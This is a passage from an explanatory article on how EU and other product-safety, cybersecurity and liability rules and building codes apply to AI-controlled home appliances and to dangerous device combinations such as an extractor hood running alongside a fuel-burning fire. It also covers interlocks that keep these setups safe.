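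A separate cut-out can therefore keep a learned boiler controller out of the high-risk category. This gives manufacturers a sensible incentive to make the boiler safe even when the AI system is wrong. The Act's high-risk duties would usually not apply to a learned temperature limiter in an electric water heater, even though it could let the water boil. The Low Voltage Directive still requires the heater to be safe.

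### Garage doors, locks and voice assistants

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, covers powered garage doors and gates but excludes most household appliances. It requires outside assessment of safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour". That would clearly include an obstacle detector that keeps learning after installation, but manufacturers may dispute whether it includes one that stops learning at the factory.

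The Cyber Resilience Act covers most connected home products, and its main duties apply from 11 December 2027. It puts smart-home assistants, door locks, cameras and alarm systems in a stricter class, whose manufacturers must follow recognised standards or obtain an outside assessment. It also requires security updates, which should install automatically by default where suitable. Automatic installation could conflict with the advice to update an interlock later than the AI system, but users must be able to postpone updates or opt out of automatic ones. An interlock made only of switches and relays has no software to update and is outside the Act.

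### Who answers for a combination

If different parts of the IEC 60335 standard cover the functions of a single appliance, IEC 60335-1 requires the assessment to account for how one function affects another, where relevant. A cooker hob with a built-in extractor is one appliance, so a laboratory has to consider how the two affect each other. This rule doesn't apply if a household buys the hob and the extractor separately.

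EU law goes somewhat further. The General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024 to risks that no more specific law covers, requires manufacturers to consider the effects of other products that people can be expected to use with theirs, including connected ones. Manufacturers can easily foresee a hood and a stove in the same home. The usual response is a warning in the manual, which doesn't stop an assistant from switching on the hood. For example, IEC 60335-2-31, the part of the standard for range hoods, requires the manual to state that adequate ventilation is needed when the hood runs alongside an appliance that burns gas or another fuel.

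The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers injuries caused by products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product. Courts must consider the foreseeable effects of other products connected to a product when deciding whether it was defective. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them.

Companies can't exclude this liability in their terms of use, so Google's statement that its automations are for convenience only would not by itself protect the company, although warnings affect how much safety a customer may expect. The victim still has to show that a product was defective, although the court gives some help in technically complex cases. Showing a defect can be difficult if the hood, the stove, the window motor and the assistant all worked as designed.

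Responsibility is clearest when one firm sells and installs the whole system, because that firm chose the combination of devices and has a contract with the customer. When residents connect products from several manufacturers themselves, nobody may have checked the combination. Residents can reduce this risk by asking one installer to take responsibility, in writing, for the interlock and every device it covers.

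### Combinations that already have rules

Specific rules have covered a few dangerous combinations for years. IEC 60335-2-53 permits remote control of a sauna heater only if the heater or the sauna door has a suitable safety switch. This requirement is close to the door-and-button rule for the sauna.

The US National Electrical Code, which is binding where a state or city has adopted it, requires transfer equipment that prevents a home's standby generator from being accidentally connected to the grid. A narrow exception allows a temporary portable generator without this equipment if qualified people supervise it and physically isolate the normal supply. European wiring rules likewise accept mechanical or electrical interlocks, or a changeover switch that disconnects one source before connecting the other.

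For the hood and the fire, Bavaria and other German states have binding fireplace regulations. An open-flued fire may share a home with an extractor fan only under one of four conditions:

- safety devices prevent the fire and the fan from running at the same time;
- safety devices monitor whether the fumes leave through the flue;
- the extraction system itself carries the fumes away;
- the design or size of the extraction system rules out a dangerous pressure drop.

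DIBt-approved window switches and flue monitors help owners meet these conditions. The rule applies to the whole home, so it doesn't matter who made the hood or whether a person or an AI system switches it on.

The International Residential Code, a model for building codes in much of the United States, instead requires a supply of replacement air for some kitchen hoods. The rule applies to hoods that can move more than 400 cubic feet of air a minute (about 189 litres a second) in homes with a fuel-burning appliance that relies on natural draught. That threshold is more than three times the fan flow that was enough to make every gas boiler in Shepherd's cold-flue tests spill fumes in light wind. Shepherd used a closed kitchen, which is a harsher test than a whole American house. But a hood well below the threshold could draw fumes into a small, airtight home, so a household that meets the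 code may still need an interlock.
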